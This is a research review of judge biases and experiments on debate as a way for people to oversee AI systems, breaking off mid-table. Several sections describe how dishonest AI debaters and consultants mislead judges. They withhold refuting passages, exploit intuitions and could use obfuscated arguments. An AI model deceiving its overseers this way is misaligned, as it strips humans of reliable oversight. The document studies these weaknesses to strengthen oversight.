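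### How arguments come to fit the verdict

In the story model, people interpret the evidence and then decide. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, found that the emerging decision also changes how people interpret the evidence. They wrote a fictional lawsuit in which a software company, Quest, sues an investor named Smith for libel. Smith has posted a negative message about Quest online, and Quest's share price has collapsed. Each side makes six arguments, on points as different as Smith's motive and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

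Before hearing about the lawsuit, 54 students rated claims similar to its arguments, posed as separate questions about unrelated companies and people. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the actual arguments. Holyoak and Simon left six students out of the main analysis because their verdicts went against their preliminary leanings. Of the 48 who remained, 26 ruled for Quest and 22 for Smith.

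On a scale from −5 (favouring Smith) to 5 (favouring Quest), the average rating rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who ruled for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who ruled for Smith. Three-quarters of the students chose one of the two highest confidence ratings out of five, though at least 22 of the 48 would have been wrong if the case had had a correct answer.

At first, only 2 of the 21 correlations among students' ratings of the six disputed points and the verdict were significantly positive, but afterwards 20 were. For example, students who thought Smith had acted out of spite were now more likely to say that the internet resembled a newspaper, although neither claim is evidence for the other. Students who found Quest's arguments stronger may simply have ruled for Quest, which could explain the change in averages but less easily explains these correlations. In another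 experiment, Holyoak and Simon made a single argument more favourable to one side, and students' ratings of the unrelated arguments moved in the same direction.

These changes are called coherence shifts. Holyoak and Simon explain them with a model in which claims and verdicts form a network. Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join claims that conflict. Each claim strengthens or weakens those linked to it until the network settles, with one set of claims strong and the rival set weak. The links work in both directions, so a claim can strengthen a verdict and the verdict can then strengthen the claim. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, point out that this process usefully lets people turn many ambiguous and conflicting cues into a conclusion they can act on. It can also make an even dispute look one-sided.

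Most of the shift seems to happen before people commit to a verdict. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001), Simon, Pham and colleagues asked 125 students to memorise the arguments in the Quest case, without telling them they would have to decide it. They still expected a shift, because research since Bartlett had shown that people organise a text as they read it. At the start, the average ratings of students who would later rule for Quest differed by 0.77 points from those of students who would later rule for Smith. The gap grew to 2.18 after they had read the case, and to only 2.67 after the verdict. In another experiment, students who expected only to hear more about the case, or to explain it to someone, shifted as much as those who knew they would have to decide it.

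Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates started with no opinion about the story, but the Quest experiments suggest that this gives only limited protection against bias. The opening statements may create a slight preference, which then affects how the judge reads the rebuttals. Simon and colleagues let students look back at the case while they rated the arguments, so forgetting is unlikely to explain the shifts in their ratings. Letting judges reread the debate transcript may therefore not prevent such shifts.

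The shifts can be reversed, however. In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* by Simon, Snow and Read (2004), when participants switched their preferred verdict, their ratings of the evidence changed to match. So a late rebuttal that changes a judge's mind could also change what they think of the earlier speeches.

People may not notice how far their views have moved. In a small experiment by Holyoak and Simon, 19 students gave their first ratings, judged the case a week later, and were asked to recall those ratings a week after that. Students who had ruled for Smith recalled an average of −1.32, when it had actually been −0.30. Those who had ruled for Quest recalled theirs almost exactly. The difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence that people come to believe they held their final view all along. Researchers could check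 for this effect in debate if the platform recorded the judge's probability after every round.

### How belief in a conclusion affects ratings of an argument

Many judges start with an opinion, especially on political or scientific questions. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates within states before and after a change in the law, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method produced which result, so a general preference for one method could not explain how the students rated the studies.

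Students on both sides thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing. This is biased assimilation, in which people readily accept evidence for their view and examine evidence against it more critically. The students also said reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions, but they were estimating their own change, which is a weaker measure than comparing their attitudes before and after. After reading only a summary of an unwelcome result, students tended to move a little towards it, but much of that movement disappeared once they had read the details and criticisms.

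More recent experiments separate the quality of an argument from the reader's agreement with it. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people how true eight political claims were and then had them rate an argument about each. Participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. In the first experiment, the effect of beliefs was about three times as large, according to a news report by Hedrih (2025), *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the second, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs, and the order made no apparent difference.

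Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, repeated the task with 152 Americans and 75-word arguments. Participants who agreed most strongly with an argument's conclusion rated its quality about 1.95 points higher on a six-point scale than those who disagreed most strongly. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than arguments that merely cited a public figure's support. This second difference would have been larger if the bad arguments had been worse, so the comparison depends on the materials. Beliefs affected the ratings of good and bad arguments about equally, so people who agreed with a conclusion still noticed flaws but rated every argument for it more generously.

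Some of the arguments in these experiments contradicted themselves by giving a reason for the conclusion, then a reason against it, then another reason for it. People rated these above the appeals to authority, perhaps because they overlooked the contradiction or explained it away. Debaters defending false answers may need to write this kind of argument if the source text contains facts that count against them, and a judge who already favours the answer would tend to rate it generously.

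### Biased recall, evaluation and search

Researchers often use "confirmation bias" for three different effects. A judge might believe, for example, that the captain in a story suspected the engineer from the beginning. With biased recall, the judge forgets a passage where the captain gave the engineer the only key. With biased evaluation, the judge remembers the passage but treats it as the captain's trick. With biased search, the judge never asks whether the captain had trusted the engineer with anything important. All three make the wrong verdict more likely, but a reminder of the passage would directly correct only the first.

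Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased recall causes biased evaluation in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*. They gave 112 people the same kind of rating task, followed by a surprise memory test. They reasoned that an argument someone agrees with might bring related knowledge to mind and so seem better supported. If so, people should recognise more of the statements that fit their beliefs, and should also mistakenly recognise more such statements they had never read.

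People's beliefs changed their quality ratings by up to 1.2 points but had no consistent effect on their memory. The exception was self-contradictory arguments, where people were slightly more confident that they had seen statements they agreed with, whether they had or not. Even there, confidence differed by only about 0.24 points on a six-point scale between the statements they agreed with least and most. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues suggest that people substitute belief for memory when the memory task is difficult.

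A debate would often be more difficult because it contains statements for both answers, as the self-contradictory arguments did, and can be many times longer than 75 words. This may partly explain why mock jurors falsely recognised sentences that fitted their verdicts while these participants mostly did not. But the experiments also differed in that the jurors had to reach a verdict, while the participants only had to rate arguments.

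Evidence for biased search comes from experiments in which people choose what to read. Taber and Lodge (2006) offered people arguments about gun control and affirmative action, each labelled with the group that wrote it. Participants who knew a lot about politics mostly chose arguments from groups on their own side. A judge who receives a finished transcript has less opportunity to do this, but still chooses which passages to reread. A judge who can question the debaters also chooses what to ask and when to stop. In Michael and colleagues' debates, a judge who stopped as soon as the case seemed clear might have missed a reply that would have changed their mind. An honest opponent reduces the problem by raising points the judge didn't ask about, but needs a round in which to do so.

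### Underweighted evidence in log odds

Biased evaluation can change a verdict. For example, a judge may think the true answer has a 20% chance of being correct, which is odds of 1 to 4. The honest debater then produces a passage that is six times as likely to appear in the story if that answer is correct as if the other one is, a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the judge should multiply the odds by this ratio, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%, and should now choose the true answer.

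With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and a weight w can represent how much of the evidence the judge actually uses:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + w × log(likelihood ratio)

A judge who updates correctly has w = 1. If the judge gives the passage half its proper weight, w is 0.5, and the odds are multiplied by the square root of 6, or about 2.45. They become 2.45 to 4, a probability of about 38%. The judge has moved in the right direction but still chooses the false answer. At half weight, this judge would pick the true answer only if the evidence favoured it by more than 16 to 1, whereas a judge who updates correctly would need more than 4 to 1.

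Underweighting evidence does less harm to a judge who starts at 50%. The same passage should raise that judge to 86%, but at half weight it raises them only to 71%, so the verdict is correct but less confident than it should be. Discounting only one side's evidence is worse. If the judge who began at 20% also sees a second passage that favours the false answer by 6 to 1, the two passages should cancel and leave the judge at 20%. But if the judge gives half weight to the passage favouring the true answer and full weight to the other, their probability for the true answer falls to about 9%. This would produce the pattern that Lord, Ross and Lepper's students reported, in which mixed evidence strengthened the opinions of people on both sides.

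### When distrust of surprising evidence is rational

A judge may have good reason to doubt surprising evidence. If a thermometer reads 50°C in London in January, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) developed a Bayesian account in which prior beliefs should affect how convincing an argument seems. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues accept that the belief effects in their experiments may be partly rational for this reason.

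Suppose two rational judges each think a source has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one picks one of two answers at random. A report in favour of answer A is therefore three times as likely if A is true (75%) as if A is false (25%). After such a report, a judge who gave A a 20% chance should move to 43%, and one who gave it 80% should move to 92%. The first judge should also lower the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 29%, while the second should raise it to 62%.

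So two rational people can disagree about the quality of a source because they started with different beliefs about its claim. The sceptic can also give less weight to what the source says next about an unrelated matter, treating it as evidence of about 1.8 to 1, while the believer treats it as about 4.2 to 1. But both should multiply their odds on A by the same factor of three. That factor already includes the sceptic's doubts about the source, so reducing it because A seemed unlikely would count the prior belief twice.

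Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it reasonable for people to judge a study partly by whether its result fitted what they already knew. They criticised the students in their study for then using these judgements to become more certain of the belief that had produced them.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *Change My View* that the same evidence can rationally move two people in opposite directions when they interpret it through different background assumptions, so such a split need not be a sign of bias. For example, one judge may assume that debaters quote heavily when the text supports them, while another assumes that heavy quotation hides missing context. A speech full of quotations could then move their views in opposite directions. Verified quotes remove some reasonable grounds for distrust, but a judge can still doubt whether the debater chose them fairly.

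Coherence shifts are harder to defend as rational. Learning that Smith was vindictive might reasonably make someone doubt that his message was true, but it shouldn't change their view of whether the internet is like a newspaper. Deans-Browne and Singmann's third experiment is also fairly strong evidence of bias. Hedrih reports that they built left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a self-contradictory argument from essentially the same sentences, changing mainly the order and the conclusion. Participants preferred the version whose conclusion favoured their own side. A Bayesian could reply that they found the conclusion itself more plausible, but this is a weak defence if the task was to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

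Experiments on debate could test for bias more directly. Before revealing which answer a piece of evidence supports, researchers could ask judges how strongly that type of evidence would count, then compare the estimate with how far the judges' probabilities move. They could also change the starting beliefs of some judges, chosen at random, by giving them a misleading hint. They could then check whether the same passage changes the log odds by the same amount in judges with and without the hint. This would require measuring the judges' background assumptions, since the hint might also change how much they trust a debater. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that changing people's beliefs directly was the next step in his research.

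When experimenters know the correct answers, they can also use calibration to check whether judges distrust debaters too much. If answers that judges consider 38% likely to be correct are in fact correct 60% of the time, the judges are giving too little weight to the evidence for those answers, even if each judge had a plausible reason for doubt.

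## How accurate human judges of debates have been

Researchers must know the right answers to tell whether judges trust debaters too much or too little. Two experiments, from 2023 and 2024, met this condition and collected at least a few hundred verdicts each. In both, judges answered questions about a science-fiction story they could not see. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates between people in the first experiment and 88% of debates between AI systems in the second. These are good results for people who had never seen the story, but their implications for the oversight of stronger AI systems are less clear.

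### Debates between people

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions with human judges between February and August 2023: 154 debates between people, 96 consultancies with a human consultant, 87 debates between copies of GPT-4 and 76 consultancies with GPT-4. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument.

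The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. They also dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation could have settled them. For each false answer, they used the wrong option that earlier readers had most often named as the best distractor.

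Judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the human consultancies. A perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because the debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

Consultants who argued for the false answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with them. An honest consultant was therefore about as useful as a debate, and the dishonest consultants made consultancy do worse overall. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and showed the judge less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%).

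The size of the advantage is uncertain because, with this many sessions, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. Michael and colleagues also added consultancy only in June, when judges already had months of practice with debates. When they checked whether differences between judges could explain the gap, it remained just significant (p = 0.0487).

Some judges did much better than others. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. These results are encouraging for Irving and Askell's hope of finding "superjudges," but luck may explain part of them. Someone with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would get 18 in a row right about 4% of the time, and 19 people had the chance to do so.

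Judges were overconfident when they felt nearly sure. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Judges were also overconfident above 90% in the other three kinds of session. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. The expected calibration error of their final verdicts was 0.11 for human debates and 0.16 or 0.17 for the other kinds of session.

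The experiment's scoring rule penalized overconfidence heavily. A judge who reported 50% and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancies they would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start. They were right three times in four, but 95% confidence in a wrong answer loses 4.32 points, while 95% confidence in a right one gains less than a point over reporting 50%.

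### GPT-4 as a debater in 2023

When GPT-4 argued, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. In each round, the two AI debaters together used about 127 characters of new quotation out of the 500 available, compared with 362 for human debaters. Of the text the AI debaters quoted, 35% repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated them worse than humans at answering their opponents.

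GPT-4 was even less convincing than human consultants when it defended a false answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the true one, the reverse of the pattern with human consultants. Judges had learned to ask about the other answer or request a summary of the whole story, and GPT-4's replies often revealed that it was lying. When the replies contained no such slip, a judge could still suspect an honest consultant of hiding something. These questions worked on a model that is now several generations old, and a consultant that lied well would make fewer slips for judges to notice.

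### A larger experiment with AI debaters

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through an annotation platform, trained them, and kept 21. They chose judges who agreed with one another and explained their reasoning well. They ignored accuracy when choosing, because nobody would have the answers in real oversight. In the final test, the judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and received no feedback. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each speech. A second model picked the version most likely to persuade a judge.

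Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions. People who can read the text get about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right, and Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the clearer questions selected for the study.

Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were equally accurate whether they read a finished transcript or commented after each round. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can comment can direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear. The result seems to conflict with pilot trials by Michael and colleagues, in which basic confusions went uncorrected when the judge did not participate. One possible reason is that questions help only if the debaters answer them well. Judges in the 2023 experiment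 often said they could not get GPT-4 to produce new quotations on request. Khan and colleagues' judges also had only two chances to comment per debate, so the result may not apply to longer exchanges or more responsive debaters.

Judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were underconfident in debates. When they read debates as finished transcripts, their verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. Judges in the 2023 experiment were most overconfident at the top of the scale. The difference between the studies may be partly an effect of the scale, because Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95%, so judges who would have reported 99% had to report less.

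Before the final test, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with different prompts, word limits and questions. Across all eight experiments, accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in debates that judges read as finished transcripts. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4 without any selection among drafts, so judges could probably have done better than the 78% in Michael and colleagues' AI debates, even with debaters of that generation.

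### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Both teams read the sessions with wrong verdicts and labelled what had gone wrong. A verdict could receive several labels. Judging by the reported percentages, Michael and colleagues labelled about 24 debates with wrong verdicts, and Khan and colleagues about 57.

| What went wrong in the debate | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, AI debaters |
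|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | No such label |
| Question was faulty | 13% | No such label |
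| Debate was hard to follow | 4% | 9% |
| Right answer was hard to show with quotations | No such label | 26% |

In both experiments, the most common problem in debates was that the honest debater failed to show the judge the right passage. Missing evidence was also the main problem in consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong in the first experiment, and 74% in the second, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants quoted whatever seemed to support the false answer and avoided the passages that would have refuted it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

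Michael and colleagues' judges also made themselves less accurate by stopping early. Besides the quarter who stopped after one round, 8% changed their minds and ended the debate immediately, before either debater could respond to the new reasoning. Khan and colleagues' debates always ran for three rounds, so their judges couldn't stop after one.

The difference in false intuitions, 29% against 5%, is based on about seven verdicts in one experiment and three in the other. Human debaters may have been better than GPT-4-Turbo at exploiting judges' intuitions. The teams may also have applied the label differently, since Michael and colleagues used it when the dishonest debater had exploited an intuition, while Khan and colleagues used it whenever the judge had relied on one.

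Michael and colleagues published two illustrative sessions on the same question, which show both main problems. The question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans, and the right answer was that he wanted scapegoats. In the debate, the honest debater's opening speech quoted a passage about the Cubans' arrest that mentioned small arms. The judge replied that the debater had not mentioned arms at all, and lowered the probability of the right answer to 30%. After the debater protested, the judge admitted to being "not sure where I was mentally last week," raised the probability to 60%, and finished at 99%.

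In the consultancy, the consultant defended the false answer, that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge asked what someone could quote to support the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested but left out their complaint that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. The judge asked for more quotations, a plot summary, and the beginning and end of the story, but never saw that passage. The judge chose the false answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting that the consultant was hiding something.

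### Which errors could involve memory

A missed argument is the error most likely to involve memory. The judge may have forgotten the argument, skipped it while reading, or remembered it and thought it weak, and someone labelling the transcript would struggle to tell which. The judge in the Pashkov debate made this mistake when first replying to the opening speeches, which suggests careless reading more than forgetting.

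Poor memory could also contribute to errors of intuition, if judges mistake their own inferences for something a debater had shown. A judge who switches sides after the latest speech may be comparing it with a faded memory of the earlier ones, and a confusing debate is harder to remember. But memory cannot explain a wrong verdict when the question was faulty or nobody quoted the relevant passage. It is also an unlikely reason for the mistake of deciding after one round, before hearing any rebuttal, because those judges had little to forget.

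Missed arguments contributed to a wrong verdict in about 6% of the human debates in the 2023 experiment (38% of the 16% that judges got wrong) and about 3% of the AI debates in the 2024 experiment. Forgetting can account for only some of these errors. However, judges may forget arguments more often than these percentages, because the teams labelled only wrong verdicts and so didn't count judges who forgot an argument but still chose the right answer.

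Neither team tested judges' recall. They inferred the causes of errors from the transcripts and from judges' comments or explanations, and a judge is unlikely to mention an argument they have forgotten. The sessions were short, averaging roughly 1,000 words in the first experiment and running to no more than 900 in the second. Michael and colleagues' judges could also see the quotations listed in story order beside the transcript. Forgetting could cause more errors in longer debates without these aids.

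### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

In both experiments, judges were ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but critics have questioned whether consultancy is the right comparison. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single consultant. However, experiments make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, which nobody does outside them.

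The human results from 2023 show how much this matters. If q is the share of cases in which the consultant argues for the right answer, and judges behave as they did in that experiment, then

accuracy = 0.88q + 0.60(1 − q).

At q = 0.5 this gives the 74% that Michael and colleagues found. At about q = 0.86 it gives 84%, the same as debate, and above that consultancy is more accurate. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would also trust it more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

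If verdicts are also used to train the model, developers need to know how much better it does by telling the truth than by lying, as well as how accurate judges are in ordinary use. In the human consultancies, judges accepted the consultant's answer about 88% of the time when it was right and 40% when it was false, a difference of 48 points. In the human debates, the right answer won 84% of the time and the false one 16%, a difference of 68 points. Neither difference depends on how often the expert is right, which is a good reason to give the consultant each side half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites a recent critique that rejects ordinary consultancy as a benchmark and proposes a measure of how strongly a protocol rewards truth over deception. By that measure, the 2023 results still favour debate.

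Another objection is that consultancy forces the expert to defend something false, which may make it too easy for debate to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this. In its consultancy, a stronger model supplies an answer without a critic, and no one has to argue for a falsehood. This is closer to normal use, but it leaves out the worst case that Michael and colleagues wanted to study.

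Debate also differs from ordinary consultancy in that the judge hears a case for each answer and each side can attack the other's case. When debate does better, either difference could be the reason. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates them with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither consultant has seen the other's. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must then come from refutation. According to *Confirmation bias*, double consultancy was the strongest alternative to debate in that study.

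The 2023 and 2024 human experiments did not include double consultancy, so they can't show how much refutation contributed. The error labels suggest that much of the benefit came from having someone present the evidence for the true answer. In the Pashkov debate, though, the honest debater had already presented the evidence, and the reply made the judge notice it.

These objections don't apply when debate is compared with no help at all. Khan and colleagues' judges were about 28 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the question and answers, so debate clearly helped people who had no other access to the story. It is still uncertain how much debate would improve on a single expert in ordinary use.

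### Newer debaters and questions without a hidden text

Today's models could remove the most common cause of error by finding better quotations for the honest side, but they could also make better arguments for false answers. The accuracy figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo don't show which effect would be larger.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters knew more about the topics than the non-expert judges, but had no hidden text to consult. Each person judged one debate, in which each side gave three speeches of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3%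 before, 48.8% after).

Debate helped here too, but 57.6% is far below the accuracy in the story experiments. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten points either way, so accuracy after the debate may have been no better than guessing. These results are only loosely comparable with the earlier studies because these judges had no verified quotations, judged only once, and often started with a mistaken belief about the topic. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports higher accuracy with debate than with consultancy, among people who already had views on COVID-19.

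Other results are less favourable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes mostly negative findings from a 2024 study by Rein, in which language models debated code before judges who had never programmed. In two experiments from 2022, Parrish and colleagues let judges look at the story under debate for 90 seconds and found that short debates did not significantly improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that those judges may have learned as much from skimming as from the debaters.

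Debate may therefore help most when judges depend on the debaters for their facts. Judges who could not read the story had to depend on them, so the 84% and 88% figures may overstate how much debate helps judges who can look things up. The figures may be more relevant when judges have no practical way to check what an AI system knows.

### Small groups, fiction and two answers

The judges in both story experiments were probably better than most people would be. Michael and colleagues' judges also worked as debaters, saw the correct answer after every session, and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges had practiced for weeks and passed a selection process. The 953 verdicts also covered only 47 questions, so one hard question could produce several wrong verdicts.

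Fiction is convenient because judges can't already know the answer, and everything relevant is in one text. A verified quotation is a fact about the story, whereas a debater in a scientific dispute could accurately quote a paper that is wrong. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need evidence that the judge can verify, because otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a rival account. Some knowledge is also hard to quote. An experienced doctor may recognise an illness from having seen many cases but be unable to point to a passage that proves it.

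The judges also knew that exactly one of the two answers counted as right, so they could choose one by discrediting the other. Outside an experiment, both answers may be wrong or the question may be unclear. Michael and colleagues dealt with unclear questions by telling judges to pick the answer they thought the question's writer had marked as correct. When someone asks an AI system for advice, no answer has been marked as correct, and the best one may depend on what that person needs.

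The debaters' only built-in advantage was access to the text. Once a debater had quoted the decisive passage, the judge could usually understand it. But a system that reasons much better than its judge might win with an argument the judge cannot follow. An obfuscated argument is a long chain of reasoning with a flaw that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Michael and colleagues saw little trouble from such arguments, but questions about short stories offer few opportunities for them.

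Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed the best strategies or given up too easily. If so, the judges were accurate partly because the dishonest debaters made mistakes. Nobody can tell from the transcripts alone, because they would have to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

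## Whether longer exchanges help or hurt the judge

Another round of debate gives the honest side a chance to expose a falsehood. It also gives the judge more to keep in mind, and gives the dishonest side another chance to mislead. Which effect wins depends partly on how good the judge's verdict already was. Let a be the chance that the judge would be right if the debate stopped now. Suppose another round corrects a share c of the verdicts that would have been wrong and spoils a share s of those that would have been right. Accuracy then rises only if

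(1 − a) × c > a × s.

The same extra round could help a weak judge and harm a good one, because more of the good judge's verdicts are already right. Judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were right 84% of the time. If another round corrects 20% of such a judge's wrong verdicts, it improves accuracy only if it turns fewer than 3.8% of the right ones wrong. For a judge who is right 60% of the time, the limit is 13.3%.

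### One and two turns with human judges

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested the shortest possible debate. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers worked separately, so neither argument replied to the other. The 194 judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the task, they saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

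Judges did best with the story and quotations and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit, possibly because many judges hardly read them. The median judge took only three seconds longer when the arguments were added to the quotations (57 seconds, up from 54), although two full-length arguments contain about 170 words. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments. Varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot also made almost no difference.

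Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies and added them in a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Ten new writers wrote counter-arguments to arguments from the first study. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers who had tried the task, and they had up to five minutes per judgement. They probably read the arguments, since in the trial they spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and 56 on the counter-arguments. They gave one verdict before seeing the counter-arguments and another afterwards, and they could abstain. The payment scheme at first made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, but Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75%.

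| What the judge saw | Abstention threshold | First verdict (correct / incorrect) | Second verdict (correct / incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% | 74.8% / 17.1% | 74.8% / 17.5% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% | 72.8% / 20.4% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| Story and quotations | 75% | 63.3% / 13.7% | 66.7% / 13.7% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% | 60.6% / 13.3% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

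When abstentions are left out, neither the arguments nor the second round had a significant effect on accuracy. In the bottom row, correct verdicts rose by 4.1 percentage points and mistakes did not rise. Most of that gain probably came from extra quotations or a second look at the story rather than from the rebuttals, because judges who saw no arguments improved by 3.4 points between the same two verdicts.

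Two turns may still be too few. The writer of a counter-argument was rebutting a stranger's argument, and nobody could reply to the counter-argument, so the judge had to work out without help whether it was misleading.

### When the judge chooses the length

In 2022 Bowman and colleagues let people question a language model for as long as they liked before answering hard multiple-choice questions. People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Gabriel Recchia and other researchers returned to these conversations in *Confirmation bias*, looking at 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered wrongly had taken 5.60 turns on average, compared with 4.52 for those who answered correctly (p = 0.013). People who asked the model nothing were the most accurate.

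Each additional turn was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. For someone with an 80% chance of being right (odds of 4 to 1), five more turns would correspond to a 74% chance (odds of about 2.8 to 1). People who restarted the conversation at least once were also less accurate. Bowman and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

People talk longer about questions they find hard, so none of this shows that long conversations cause mistakes. Suppose half the questions are easy, and people take 3.5 turns on them and get 90% right. The other half are hard, and people take 6 turns and get 60% right. If the number of turns doesn't affect accuracy on either kind, correct answers will follow 4.5 turns on average and wrong answers 5.5, which is nearly the gap that Recchia and colleagues found.

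They think many people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That would explain why accuracy was highest when people said nothing to the model. It also fits the results on QuALITY, where people had only five minutes, too little time to read the stories, so hardly anyone could know the answer in advance. There, the number of turns had no significant relation to accuracy. If long conversations were confusing people badly, the effect should probably have appeared there too, unless what people learned from the extra turns made up for it.

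The same difficulty arises in any debate where the judge decides when to stop, because an unsure judge is more likely to ask for another round. In Michael and colleagues' debates, participants could take their turns whenever they logged in, with some hours set aside each week, so a longer debate may also have taken more days, giving the judge more time to forget how it began.

Recchia and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment. They gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers and let them talk to GPT-3.5. Half also read a one-turn debate with an argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read the debate were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Reading the debate did no obvious harm, but people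 would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer.

### Rebuttals with AI judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal compared verdicts from full debates with verdicts from debates without the later rounds. In the full version, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the shorter version, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's opening response.

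The measure is macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying incorrect ones. It penalizes judges who approve everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate beat open consultancy with three of the five pairs of models. With those three pairs, the full and shortened debates led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of task and models, and debate helped in five of them.

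| Task and AI judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's opening | Full consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
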